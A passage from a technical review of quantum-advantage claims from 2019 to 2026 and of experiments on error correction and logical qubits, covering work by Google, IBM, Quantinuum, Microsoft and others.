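Other critics reject the assumption that noise will keep falling as machines grow. If the error rate per gate stays constant while the number of qubits increases, an efficient classical algorithm exists, and the quantum lead eventually disappears. Hangleiter replies that engineers have been reducing errors about as fast as they have been adding qubits, and that error correction can continue the trend. As a rough check, multiplying the number of qubits by the two-qubit error rate gives 0.32 for Google's first experiment, 0.28 for its second and 0.33 for USTC's 83 qubits.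 By this measure, errors in the superconducting machines have fallen only about as fast as qubits were added, and much of the machines' improvement came from better readout. Quantinuum's 56 qubits give 0.08, which is a much stronger case.

Hangleiter considers the theory of how hard the task is to be the weakest part of the evidence. The best mathematical arguments that random circuits are hard for classical computers apply to nearly perfect machines, with fidelities of perhaps 90 per cent. At 0.1 per cent fidelity, the case for hardness rests mainly on the fact that people have tried and failed to find an efficient classical algorithm. He points out that confidence in the hardness of most problems, including factoring, ultimately has the same basis. However, researchers have spent decades looking for such an algorithm for factoring and only a few years looking for one for low-fidelity sampling.

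### Trusting nature and trusting a vendor

Hangleiter compares the state of the evidence to early tests of Bell's inequality. In the 1980s, Alain Aspect and others measured pairs of entangled particles to test whether a theory in which influences act only locally could explain the results. Their experiments left loopholes, so a determined sceptic could still devise a contrived explanation. Most physicists accepted the results anyway, and later experiments closed the loopholes. Hangleiter also mentions the discoveries of the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, which likewise relied on models of noise and long chains of inference.

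The comparison works for half of the claim. Physicists routinely accept the kind of evidence used to show that a machine sampled from a state with a certain fidelity. But no measurement on the quantum machine can show whether a classical computer could have done the same, because that depends on algorithms, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The physics of the 2019 experiment held up, but its claim about classical computers did not. A better algorithm could still overturn the later claims of quantum advantage, though it could not overturn a Bell test. The larger experiments have much more room for error than Sycamore had, and the 70-qubit result has now survived about as long as Google's first claim did. It is reasonable to accept provisionally that these experiments have reached the milestone by Preskill's definition.

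Even that verdict assumes an honest experiment. Physicists studying nature need not guard against deliberate deception, but a cryptographer has to consider that a vendor might sell a classical machine as a quantum one. Martinis and Boixo named certified random numbers as an early use for Sycamore, and a customer buying them needs proof that a quantum process produced them. The customer sees only strings of zeros and ones, and cannot inspect the gates or choose a different measurement.

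Only the XEB score matters to the customer, and the quantum lead on that score is narrow. On circuits like Google's and USTC's, the signal decays at a rate of 0.4 to 0.5 per layer for the best spoofers and 0.2 to 0.4 for the quantum machines, so a moderately better spoofer could catch up. The customer also cannot calculate the score for circuits that are hard enough to be worth running.

Hangleiter considers this the biggest weakness of the experiments and wants the next milestone to address it. Cryptographers have designed tests that a classical computer can check and a dishonest vendor cannot fake, but running them would take a quantum computer nearly as large as one that could factor big numbers. He hopes to find a less demanding test for machines with about 100 logical qubits. One approach is to build a hidden symmetry into an otherwise random circuit, so that its designer can recognise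 a correct answer. Experimenters had begun to try such circuits at full scale by the time he revised his paper in September 2026.

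## Later claims of quantum advantage, 2023 to 2026

Google's 2019 task had no practical use, and nobody could directly check the hardest results. Since 2023 most claimants have picked tasks that yield either a quantity physicists want to know or an output whose quality can be tested. Programmers using classical computers have challenged several of these claims, in one case within about two weeks. IBM, which disputed Google's claim in 2019, has since made its own claims and helped write the rules for judging such claims.

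### Magnets, spin glasses and echoes

In June 2023 IBM researchers used a 127-qubit processor to simulate a "kicked" magnet, a grid of spins (tiny magnets) that interact with their neighbours and receive regular sideways pushes from a magnetic field. They wanted to estimate averages, such as the magnetisation after a given number of kicks. Noise shifts these averages, so the team deliberately increased the noise, measured how the averages changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This kind of correction, called error mitigation, improves an average over many runs but does not correct any single run.

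IBM claimed "utility", not advantage, for its kicked-magnet experiment. IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) explains utility as reliable computation beyond the reach of brute-force simulation, which for 127 qubits would mean storing 2¹²⁷ numbers. Two groups soon showed that the experiment could be simulated without brute force, which doesn't contradict IBM's claim. The first group used a tensor network, which can follow the circuit with little computation because each qubit on IBM's chip has at most three neighbours and the closed loops are long, so the circuit resembles a branching tree. The second group tracked the measured quantity backwards through the circuit and kept only the terms that mattered. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists the kicked magnet among several experiments whose results classical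 algorithms later reproduced.

A task can look much harder than it is if nobody has tried to simulate it on a classical computer. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), by researchers who build quantum computers from single atoms, warns that the target for quantum advantage can change "drastically from one day to the next" when a problem has not been studied classically.

D-Wave's claim of March 2025 went further than IBM's. The company builds quantum annealers, which gradually change the conditions of a magnetic system instead of applying gates. Its researchers simulated spin glasses, magnets whose interactions conflict at random, and said that their machine had done in minutes what would take a supercomputer nearly a million years. Their estimate assumed that the supercomputer would use tensor networks that arrange the spins in a line. The same month, Joseph Tindall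 of the Flatiron Institute in New York and his colleagues used networks shaped like the two- and three-dimensional lattices. They reached state-of-the-art accuracy with modest computing resources and simulated more than 300 spins. D-Wave answered that they had not covered every lattice, size and measured quantity in its paper. The million-year estimate therefore does not hold for the lattices they did cover, but the claim is still disputed for the rest.

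In October 2025, Google announced an experiment it called Quantum Echoes. On 65 qubits of its Willow chip, the team ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards, and measured how far the disturbance had spread. Doing this twice in a row makes different paths through the circuit interfere, and the interference is hard for a classical computer to calculate. Google estimated that the computation takes about two hours on Willow and would take about three years on the supercomputer Frontier, roughly 13,000 times as long. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who helped develop the theory behind such experiments, reported it on his blog as an announcement of "verifiable quantum advantage".

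"Verifiable" means that another quantum computer could measure the same number, whereas two runs of random circuit sampling almost never give the same string. The margin is much smaller than the 10,000 years claimed in 2019, and it also depends on which classical algorithms the team tried. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues cited classical replies to several earlier experiments but none to this one, which is weak evidence that the claim still stands.

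### IBM's definition and the Tracker

IBM and Pasqal, a French company that builds neutral-atom machines, proposed a common standard for quantum advantage. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions. Someone must be able to validate the output rigorously, and the quantum computer, by itself or combined with a classical one, must beat classical computing alone on efficiency, cost or accuracy.

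Lanes and colleagues accept several kinds of validation. A team can prove error bars for its computation, choose a problem such as factoring, where a classical computer can easily check the answer, or choose a problem whose answers anyone can rank. For example, a valid approximation to the lowest energy of a molecule never falls below the true value, so the lowest figure is the best. Random circuit sampling on noisy machines allowed none of these, and Lanes and colleagues called earlier claims based on it "unsubstantiated".

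This complaint differed from IBM's first, which concerned speed. Even by IBM's 2019 figures, Sycamore was far faster than a supercomputer, which would satisfy the framework's efficiency condition. The new standard requires stricter checking than Google's but a smaller speedup. It also suits IBM, because it accepts proven error mitigation and the discarding of faulty runs, two methods IBM relies on. The demand for validation is still fair, and it matches what many outside physicists found missing in 2019.

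The framework treats each claim as a hypothesis that others should try to refute, and predicts a series of increasingly strong demonstrations. To speed up this process, IBM, Algorithmiq, the Flatiron Institute and the start-up BlueQubit helped launch the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site, in November 2025. Teams post circuits, results and running times there, and anyone can post a faster or more accurate classical calculation. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* describes three groups of entries: averages with error bars, problems whose answers can be ranked, and problems whose answers a classical computer can check.

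IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes how quickly the lead can change between quantum and classical methods. BlueQubit used "peaked" circuits, which look random but produce one string far more often than any other. The circuit's designer knows that string in advance and can check the answer without a simulation. In October 2025 a Quantinuum machine found the string in about two hours, and BlueQubit estimated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. In December an IBM processor solved a version with 5,000 two-qubit gates in under 12 minutes, compared with a classical estimate of almost four months. By February 2026 new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour.

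IBM predicted in 2025 that researchers would agree on the first demonstrations of advantage by the end of 2026. On 30 July 2026 it announced three candidates, with the University of Chicago, the Israeli company Qedma and the Finnish company Algorithmiq. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. The news site PostQuantum pointed out that the Tracker listed all three as candidates for further testing.

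### How the Chicago experiment bounds its own fidelity

The experiment with Chicago used random circuits again and was meant to provide the check that Google's experiment had lacked. Its first version used 70 qubits in a line. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version with 64 qubits in a ring. The figures below are for the revised version.

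The team starts with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, a restricted family of operations. Such a circuit can entangle all its qubits, yet a classical computer can simulate it easily. Its fidelity is also easy to measure. For the perfect output state there are 2ⁿ different measurements, called stabilisers, whose results are certain. Scoring each result +1 if it is the expected one and −1 if it is not, the fidelity is

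F = average score over all 2ⁿ stabilisers

Fidelity is an average over all the stabilisers, so a random sample of them is enough to estimate it. The team sampled 80, ran the circuit 250,000 times for each, and found a fidelity of 0.38. This method needs no assumption about the noise in the hardware.

Without error checks, a circuit of this size would have had a fidelity of only about 0.003. The team raised the fidelity 131-fold by adding 12 qubits that act as checks and discarding every run in which any check gave the wrong result. These qubits interact with the other 64 during the run, and each gives a known result at the end if there are no errors. The checks catch 93 per cent of single errors, but only about one run in 2,600 passes them all.

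A classical computer could do everything described so far. To make the circuit hard to simulate, the team adds 314 T gates, each of which rotates a qubit's state by 45 degrees about the Z axis. T gates are not Clifford gates, and the computation required by one standard method of simulation grows exponentially with their number. For this circuit, that method would need an estimated 2^(0.228 × 314) terms, or about 4 × 10²¹.

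The T gates must be placed where they do not affect the checks. The team traces each check backwards through the circuit to work out which errors at each point would change its result. At some points, a Z error would not change the result of any check. A T gate is a partial rotation about the same axis, so it does not change the results at those points either. The circuits with and without T gates therefore detect exactly the same errors.

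Nobody can measure the fidelity of the hard circuit directly, but the easy one limits how low it can be. Among the runs that pass the checks, some had no fault at all, and some had a fault that happened not to damage the final state. The fidelity of the easy circuit is the sum of the two:

F(easy) = P(no fault) + P(harmless fault)

Adding T gates does not change the first term. In the worst case, it turns every harmless fault into a harmful one, so

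F(hard) ≥ F(easy) − P(harmless fault)

Harmless faults are rare in a random Clifford circuit, and their share was at most about 0.010 in simulations of the noise. Using the conservative end of both estimates, the team concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the fidelity of the hard circuit was at least 0.349.

The argument assumes that the noise consists of random X, Y and Z errors and that T gates add none of their own. The team randomises its gates to make the first assumption more accurate. The second is plausible because IBM's machines perform a T gate by shifting the phase of later control pulses, without an extra operation on the qubit. Runs with and without T gates also passed the checks equally often. The team also ran circuits with 5 T gates, few enough to measure the fidelity directly, and with 75, few enough to calculate the XEB score classically. Both results agreed with the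 bound.

This is a much better check than Google's method of scoring simplified circuits and extrapolating. The easy and hard circuits have the same size, two-qubit gates and checks, and the team alternated between them for five hours so that drifting noise would affect both alike. But the certificate works only for someone who trusts the machine and its operators, so a customer who received only the output strings could not use it.

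### Three rounds with the classical challengers

The first version of IBM's doped Clifford sampling experiment had 468 T gates, and IBM reported a fidelity of at least 0.284. Its claim to quantum advantage lasted less than a month. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) responded in August with *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Feng Pan had also helped to simulate Google's 2019 experiment.

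Their tensor network processed the line of qubits from one end to the other, instead of following the circuit through time. Neighbouring qubits interact in every second layer, so in a circuit of 70 layers only 35 gates link the part already processed to the rest. Each link has two possible values, so the computer has to hold 2³⁵ numbers, 256 times fewer than in one of IBM's estimates. The T gates, which were supposed to make the problem hard, do not affect the amount of computation, because each acts on a single qubit and adds no links.

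Manabe and colleagues used 256 graphics processors to calculate, in 37 minutes, the probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published. They estimated that producing samples of the same quality would take about 11 minutes. The quantum computer had taken 16, so the simulation refuted the claim of advantage. The probabilities also gave an independent estimate of the fidelity, 0.35 (range 0.30 to 0.40), which supported IBM's certificate.

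IBM and Chicago then joined the ends of the line to make a ring, so the sweep had no end to start from. The three challengers became co-authors on the revised paper and calculated that their exact method would be impractical for the new circuit.

In November, Qiu and colleagues used a different method to sample the ring circuit on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds for the quantum computer. They replaced each T gate with an extra qubit and summed over the extra qubits in an order that kept the intermediate tables small. They also recalculated part of the output for 64 randomly chosen samples at higher precision, which showed that the simulation's fidelity was at least 0.908. With only 64 samples, this check could not have established a lower bound above 0.911 even for a perfect simulation.

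Qiu and colleagues traced the weakness to the error checks. The more errors the checks catch, the fewer places remain for T gates, and most of those places are near the end of the circuit. In the ring circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50. Late T gates have little time to affect other qubits and add almost no work for a simulator. When they moved T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks, about six were enough to make the circuit too hard for their program to simulate.

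Within a week of receiving this result, the experimenters posted a third circuit.

| Version, 2026 | Arrangement | Check qubits | Fidelity at least | Classical reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 70 qubits in a line | 27 | 0.284 | probabilities calculated in August |
| September | 64 qubits in a ring | 12 | 0.349 | sampled in November |
| November | 64 qubits, with 35 early T gates | 7 | 0.162 | none by late November |

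The third version is much harder to simulate and has a much weaker certificate. Qiu and colleagues caution that two circuits do not establish a general rule, and they prove that some circuits have no such trade-off. Future experimenters might be able to combine many early T gates with good checks.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates. The simulation took 21 minutes, whereas the experimenters had estimated that a classical computer could need up to 10²⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The circuit entangled its qubits so thoroughly that half of the output bits were independent and uniformly random, so a classical computer could generate them directly, and the other half depended on a state of only 35 qubits.

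BlueQubit went back to ordinary random circuits. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits of an IBM processor available to customers over the internet, without special calibration. They estimated the fidelity by scoring separate patches of the chip and by running circuits followed by their reverse to see whether the qubits returned to their starting state. The two estimates agreed at every circuit depth where they had both. The claim dates from September 2026, so challengers have had little time to answer it. The evidence is also indirect, of a kind that IBM had rejected in its own framework a year earlier.

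### The claims with Qedma and Algorithmiq

The other two July claims concern averages, like the kicked magnet of 2023, and their tasks are closer to ordinary physics. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026), from Qedma, IBM, BlueQubit and the Japanese institute RIKEN, studies another magnet under a repeating drive. Such a system normally absorbs energy until its structure disappears, but in simulations of small systems with certain settings, the magnetisation swung back and forth once every four drive cycles for a long time. The swings were smaller in larger systems, and exact simulation, which had reached 35 qubits, could not show whether they would vanish in a large one.

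The team measured systems of 51 and 74 qubits and found that the swings shrank surprisingly slowly, which suggests they persist at any size. Classical methods gave exact or reliable results for about the first 11 cycles of the 51-qubit system, and the quantum results agreed with them. Beyond that, tensor networks stopped giving stable answers. A method that tracks the measured quantity backwards also failed, even with about a trillion terms spread over 12,888 nodes of the supercomputer Fugaku. The team therefore compared two forms of error mitigation and repeated selected measurements on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines. Agreement between such different kinds of hardware is good evidence because they are unlikely to have the same errors.

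Algorithmiq and IBM measured an echo in a 56-qubit circuit, as reported in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). The team ran the circuit, disturbed some of the qubits slightly, ran the circuit back, and measured how much of the original signal returned. Noise also weakens the signal. Without the disturbance, a noiseless circuit would return an echo of exactly 1, so the team attributed any shortfall to noise and corrected its other results by dividing them by the measured undisturbed echo.

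This correction assumes that noise weakens the signal equally for every size of disturbance. To test the assumption on the hard circuit, Barron and colleagues deliberately changed the noise and switched between devices. The raw signals varied by a factor of two, while the corrected ones stayed within 0.03 of each other. The two main classical methods disagreed over much of the range. One matched the quantum result when the circuit almost undid itself, and the other matched it when the circuit scrambled the signal thoroughly. The team also tried a more resource-intensive form of mitigation on circuits of about 1,000 two-qubit gates. Its error bounds depend on an accurate model of the noise.

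Earlier echo circuits on the Tracker show how hard such results are to judge. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* gave these values for the same quantity in May 2026:

| Circuit | Quantum computer | Random sampling on one Apple computer | Tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.65–0.66 | 0.62 | 0.88–0.94 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.87–0.95 |

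All three methods agree on the smallest circuit. On the larger ones, the Apple computer's results are fairly close to the quantum computer's and take less than half the time, but nobody knows the true values. The page's maintainers ask for error bars with a mathematical proof, and none of these entries has any. Barron and colleagues claim only that the quantum estimate is the most credible of those they considered, which is reasonable but weaker than "advantage" suggests.

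### Can anyone check a result without matching it?

In July 2026, shortly before IBM's announcement, the philosopher of physics Amit Hagar argued in *The Quantum Advantage Bind* that the whole series of claims has a logical flaw. He reasons that someone has to check a quantum computer's answer before believing it, and that the only general way to check it is to run the same calculation on a classical computer. If the classical computer succeeds, it has matched the quantum one and the advantage is gone, but if it fails, the answer remains unchecked. Teams test their machines on problems that classical computers can solve, then claim an advantage on harder ones, where Hagar says they have assumed the error rates without measuring them.

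The argument does not apply to factoring, as Hagar agrees. Finding the factors of a large number is extremely hard for any known classical method, but checking them takes one multiplication. He concludes that an advantage can be checked once people use the answer for something, such as breaking a code or predicting how a molecule behaves.

He makes the same exception for the cryptographers' tests, but objects that no demonstration of advantage has used one. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* explains that these tests, like factoring, still need a larger machine than is available.

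Peaked circuits are a counterexample to Hagar's rule. Between October 2025 and February 2026, BlueQubit had a quantum answer that it could check immediately and that no classical computer had reproduced. Classical methods caught up later because someone found better algorithms, which can happen to any claim, checkable or not. The rule therefore does not always hold, although it describes how most of these contests have ended.

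The Chicago method is the most interesting test because it checks how well the machine ran without checking the answer. Hagar could reply that it still relies on an easy circuit to justify trust in a hard one. But this step is much smaller than the ones he criticises, and later simulations showed that it was sound. They gave fidelity estimates of 0.35 for the line and 0.39 for the ring, both consistent with the certified minimum. However, Qiu and colleagues found that the features that made the fidelity measurable also made the two circuits they sampled easy to simulate. In these cases, the results that could be checked could indeed be matched by classical simulation, though for engineering reasons that a better design might overcome.

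### Five properties of an ideal advantage

Hsin-Yuan Huang, Soonwon Choi, Jarrod McClean and John Preskill have proposed a broader standard than IBM's. In *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), they name five properties of an ideal advantage:

- **Predictability:** theory gives good reason to expect the advantage before anyone builds the machine.
- **Typicality:** the advantage holds for ordinary cases of a problem as well as for specially chosen ones.
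- **Robustness:** it survives noise and other imperfections.
- **Verifiability:** someone can check that the result is correct.
- **Usefulness:** people want the answer.

Factoring does well on all of these criteria except robustness, since it needs a machine that corrects its own errors. Random circuit sampling has a fairly strong theory and works for typical random circuits, but it is hard to verify and has few uses. The Chicago experiment is more robust and easier to verify than random circuit sampling, but no more useful.

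The simulations of magnets and echoes are more useful, but they are weak on typicality. Leviatan and colleagues searched a range of settings for one that produced both heavy entanglement and a visible signal, because most settings gave only one of the two. Barron and colleagues designed their circuit so that the leading classical methods give different results but the experiment still works. A physicist who wants to simulate a different magnet therefore cannot assume that a quantum computer would have the same advantage. Both experiments are also weak on predictability, because the main evidence that their tasks are hard is that the classical methods the teams tried did not work.

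## Logical qubits and the error-correction threshold

Researchers who claimed quantum advantage either tolerated their machines' errors, averaged them out or discarded the runs that had gone wrong. Most useful algorithms are too long for any of these methods to work. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) estimates that the least demanding useful applications need about 100 qubits with an error rate of one in 10 billion, and the most demanding need more than 1,000 qubits with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. Good physical gates fail about once in 1,000 operations. To close the gap, physicists plan to compute with logical qubits, each encoded across many physical ones.

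Since 2023, teams have announced success with logical qubits on the strength of four different milestones:

- A logical qubit outlives the best physical qubit in it.
- The logical error rate falls as the code grows.
- A machine runs a large number of logical qubits.
- A machine completes a long computation while correcting errors again and again.

Users need the last of these, and a machine can reach one of the others while being far from it.

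### How a code protects a qubit

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and measuring it destroys its state, so a quantum code has to find errors without measuring the information it protects. It entangles a group of "data" qubits so that only the group as a whole holds the logical state, and checks relations between neighbouring qubits.

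In the surface code, which Google uses, the data qubits form a square grid with *d* qubits on each side, and *d*² − 1 "measure" qubits sit between them. In every cycle, each measure qubit interacts with its two or four neighbouring data qubits and is then measured. This check shows, for example, whether an even or odd number of those neighbours are in state 1. Some checks detect bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and others detect phase flips, which change the sign between the two parts of a qubit's state. An error changes the results of nearby checks, and a classical program called the decoder uses the pattern of changes to infer which errors most likely occurred.

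*Scaling and logic in the color code on a superconducting quantum processor* (2024) defines the code distance *d* as the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical state without triggering any check. In the surface code, such errors form a line from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. A code can correct (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so distance 3 corrects one error and distance 5 corrects two. A distance-2 code can detect an error but not locate it, so it corrects none. A distance-4 code can correct one error and detect two.

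### The threshold and Lambda

A larger code can correct more errors, but it also has more parts that can fail. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, explains that the outcome depends on whether the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold. Below it, increasing the distance reduces the logical error rate, in principle to any level. Above it, encoding is "self defeating". For the surface code, the logical error per cycle at distance *d* is roughly

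ε(*d*) = A × (*p* / *p*_threshold)^((*d* + 1)/2)

where A is a constant. The exponent is the number of physical errors it takes to defeat the decoder. At distance 5, a line of five errors would cross the grid unnoticed. If three of those five occur, the checks show the same pattern as if only the other two had. The decoder chooses the explanation with fewer errors, "corrects" the wrong two qubits and completes the line. Three independent errors have a probability proportional to *p*³, which matches the exponent (5 + 1)/2.

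The suppression factor Lambda (Λ) is the improvement from increasing the distance by two:

Λ = ε(*d*) / ε(*d* + 2) ≈ *p*_threshold / *p*

When physical errors are at half the threshold, Λ is 2 and each step halves the logical error, whereas at twice the threshold each step doubles it. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent in simulations of the surface code, and cites theoretical values of up to 1.1 per cent for other noise models and decoders.

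### Google's two tests

Google first compared two code sizes in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), which Nature published in 2023. On a 72-qubit chip, the team ran a distance-5 code on 49 qubits and four distance-3 codes on the quadrants of the same grid. They prepared a known logical state, ran up to 25 error-checking cycles, and counted a failure whenever the corrected result differed from the starting state.

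The distance-5 code had an error rate of 2.914 per cent per cycle, against an average of 3.028 per cent for the four distance-3 codes. This was an improvement of about 4 per cent (Λ, the ratio of the two rates, was 1.04), but two of the distance-3 codes had lower error rates than the distance-5 code. With a faster decoder, the improvement was only 2 per cent.

The team called this the first experiment in which error correction began to improve as qubits were added. However, Google had seen the logical error fall over only one small step in code size, and the team explained why the improvement might not continue. Simulations placed the chip in a "crossover regime", where enlarging the code reduces the logical error at first and then increases it. The team estimated that the components had to improve by at least 20 per cent for the chip to get below the threshold.

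The second test used Willow, a 105-qubit chip whose qubits keep their energy for an average of 68 microseconds, up from 20 on the earlier chip. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes a distance-7 code with 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits and four extra qubits that help remove "leakage", in which a qubit leaves its two working levels. The team compared it with nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on the same chip, for up to 250 cycles.

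On Willow, Λ was 2.14 ± 0.02 and the distance-7 error was 0.143 per cent per cycle. These figures imply an error of about 0.31 per cent per cycle at distance 5, roughly a tenth of the 2023 figure. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit, so Willow reached the first two milestones together. Physicists had passed the lifetime test before, but with codes that use the many energy levels of a single oscillator.

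The Google team also tested the threshold by deliberately adding noise. As the noise rose, the advantage of the larger codes shrank until the logical error rates for all three code distances met. This is strong evidence because the team controlled the noise, the one variable that should matter according to the theory.

The record figures came from a decoder that processed the data afterwards. A real computation needs decoding while it runs, since some later operations depend on earlier results. On a separate 72-qubit chip, the team decoded a distance-5 code in real time, with an average delay of 63 microseconds that did not grow over a million cycles. The error rose from 0.27 to 0.35 per cent, but Λ was still about 2.

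### Extrapolating to one error in a million

Ten more steps from distance 7 lead to distance 27. At a Λ of 2.14, they divide the error by 2.14¹⁰, or about 2,000:

0.00143 / 2,000 ≈ 0.0000007

A distance-27 code would have a logical error rate just below one in a million, while distance 25 would give about 1.5 in a million. Distance 27 needs 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, the figure Google's paper gives, so one logical qubit would take about as many qubits as 14 Willow chips have. The same calculation for an error rate of one in 10 billion gives distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits, so 100 such logical qubits would need about half a million physical qubits.

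The National Academies' count of logical qubits requires each one to fail less than once in 10¹² operations. If one cycle counts as an operation, a single logical qubit that meets this standard would need a code distance of 63, or 7,937 physical qubits. Willow has 105 physical qubits, which gives it a score of 0.013 logical qubits.

Reducing physical errors would help far more than building larger chips. By the scaling law, halving the physical error rate would double Λ and reduce the requirement for a logical error rate of one in a million to distance 15 and 449 qubits. The real saving would probably be smaller, because when the Google team varied the noise, logical errors responded less steeply than the law predicts, with about 80 per cent of the ideal exponent. The team suspects that some errors were correlated.

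The extrapolation also assumes that Λ stays the same up to distance 27, but the team measured it only from distance 3 to 7 and simulated codes up to distance 11. All 1,457 qubits would have to be as good as the 101 on Willow, and the decoder would have to keep up with 15 times as many check results per cycle.

The scaling law assumes that errors are mostly independent. Rare bursts of errors can break that assumption without showing up in a short test. To look for them, the Google team used a repetition code, which protects against only one of the two kinds of error and so reaches very low error rates with few qubits. They ran 20 billion cycles at distance 29. The error rate fell as expected up to about distance 15, then levelled off near one in 10 billion because, about once an hour, a burst of errors hit around 30 neighbouring qubits at the same time. The team did not know what caused the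 bursts.

On an earlier chip, bursts of errors every ten seconds set a floor of about one error in a million. Google largely removed the bursts by redesigning part of the qubits. The newer floor is 10,000 times lower than the error rate in the distance-27 extrapolation, so it need not prevent that result. But it would stop progress at the low end of what Troyer and colleagues consider useful.

Willow only stored a logical qubit, and computing with one is harder. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports logical gates on another chip. In simulations of three gates based on that chip's noise, the gates were in the crossover regime, as Google's memory had been in 2023. Larger codes clearly helped all three only after the simulated physical errors were halved.

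### The 800-fold improvement

In April 2024 Microsoft and Quantinuum reported logical error rates up to 800 times lower than physical ones. Paetznick, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of logical qubits and repeated error correction with better-than-physical error rates*, used a distance-4 code that stores two logical qubits in 12 trapped ions. They entangled two such blocks, measured each pair of logical qubits and counted an error if the two results failed to match. They analysed the same data in two ways:

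| Method | Runs kept | Errors | Error rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits, no code | 16,000 of 16,000 | 125 | 0.8% | |
| Code, correcting errors | 15,483 of 22,000 | 26 | 0.17% | 4.7 |
| Code, correcting some errors and discarding other runs | 15,409 of 22,000 | 0 | 0.001% | 800 |

One of the two analyses of the code discarded 74 runs, half a per cent of the total, and those runs contained all 26 errors. In each of the 74, the checks had shown a pattern with more than one equally likely cause, so the decoder could only guess. Discarding these runs raised the improvement from 4.7-fold to 800-fold.

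The figure of 800 is also statistically uncertain. The team observed no errors, so it could only estimate the error rate, which it put at 0.001 per cent with an upper limit of 0.016 per cent. At the upper limit, the gain would be about 50, which is still a large improvement.

Discarding runs because of errors detected during the computation is called post-selection. Paetznick and colleagues had already rejected 30 per cent of the runs while preparing the entangled state, a step they call pre-selection. They argue that pre-selection can scale, because a larger machine could prepare many states in advance and use only the good ones. Post-selection throws away work the machine has already done, and they concede that it is "not scalable in a strict sense".

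If a share *q* of runs survives each round of checks, only *q*ᴺ survive N rounds, so the surviving share shrinks exponentially. In the team's experiments with repeated correction, 70 per cent of runs survived one round, 50 per cent survived two and 36 per cent survived three, though pre-selection caused most of the losses. The improvement over physical qubits fell from at least 25-fold after one round to between 2.4-fold and 5-fold after three.

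Nature published a later version of the work in 2026, with "correction and detection" in the title. In *Microsoft’s application of error correction to trapped-ion qubits published in Nature*, Troyer reported gains of 11 to 800 times and an error per round of correction 51 times lower than a physical baseline. In *From research to product engineering*, his Microsoft colleagues Paetznick and Reichardt described the experiments as "hand-built", with every circuit tailored to the set-up.

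### Forty-eight and seventy logical qubits

A count of logical qubits can rise quickly if each one has little protection. *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* (Bluvstein, Evered and colleagues, December 2023), from a team at Harvard and the company QuEra, reported circuits with 48 logical qubits. The team used single atoms as physical qubits and encoded three logical qubits in each block of eight atoms, so 48 took only 128 atoms. The blocks could correct bit flips but only detect phase flips. The circuits were substantial, with 228 logical two-qubit gates, and they beat unencoded ones when the team discarded runs with detected errors.

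In a separate experiment with four better-protected logical qubits, the same team found that the fidelity of their entangled state rose as they discarded more data. It was 72 per cent when they rejected only faulty preparations, about 90 per cent when they discarded half the data, and 99.85 per cent when they kept only runs in which every check was clean.

Bluvstein and colleagues also tested whether errors fall as the code gets larger. They entangled two surface-code qubits and found that the error shrank as the code distance increased from 3 to 7. But they ran only one round of checks before the gate and did not fully protect the preparation against errors. The improvement appeared only when they decoded the two logical qubits together. With a conventional decoder, the error grew with distance. The paper thus contains evidence for two milestones, but the 48 logical qubits were not the ones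 whose errors fell with distance.

IBM and the University of Chicago ran the experiment behind one of the July 2026 quantum advantage claims. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* described it as a "70-logical-qubit computation" with roughly a tenfold reduction in effective gate error. The revised version uses 76 physical qubits for 64 logical qubits, or about 1.2 per logical qubit, while Willow used 101 physical qubits for a single logical qubit.

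The overhead is this low because the code only detects errors. Only one run in 2,600 passed the checks, so the team needed 14.5 minutes to collect 1,389 good samples. If each half of a circuit twice as long had the same chance of passing, one run in 7 million would pass, and collecting as many samples would take about 26 days. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone is "not scalable indefinitely".

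In September 2026, Infleqtion, another company that computes with atoms, reported 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026) pointed out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the company's code has distance 2, so it too can detect errors but not correct them.

### The case for detecting errors

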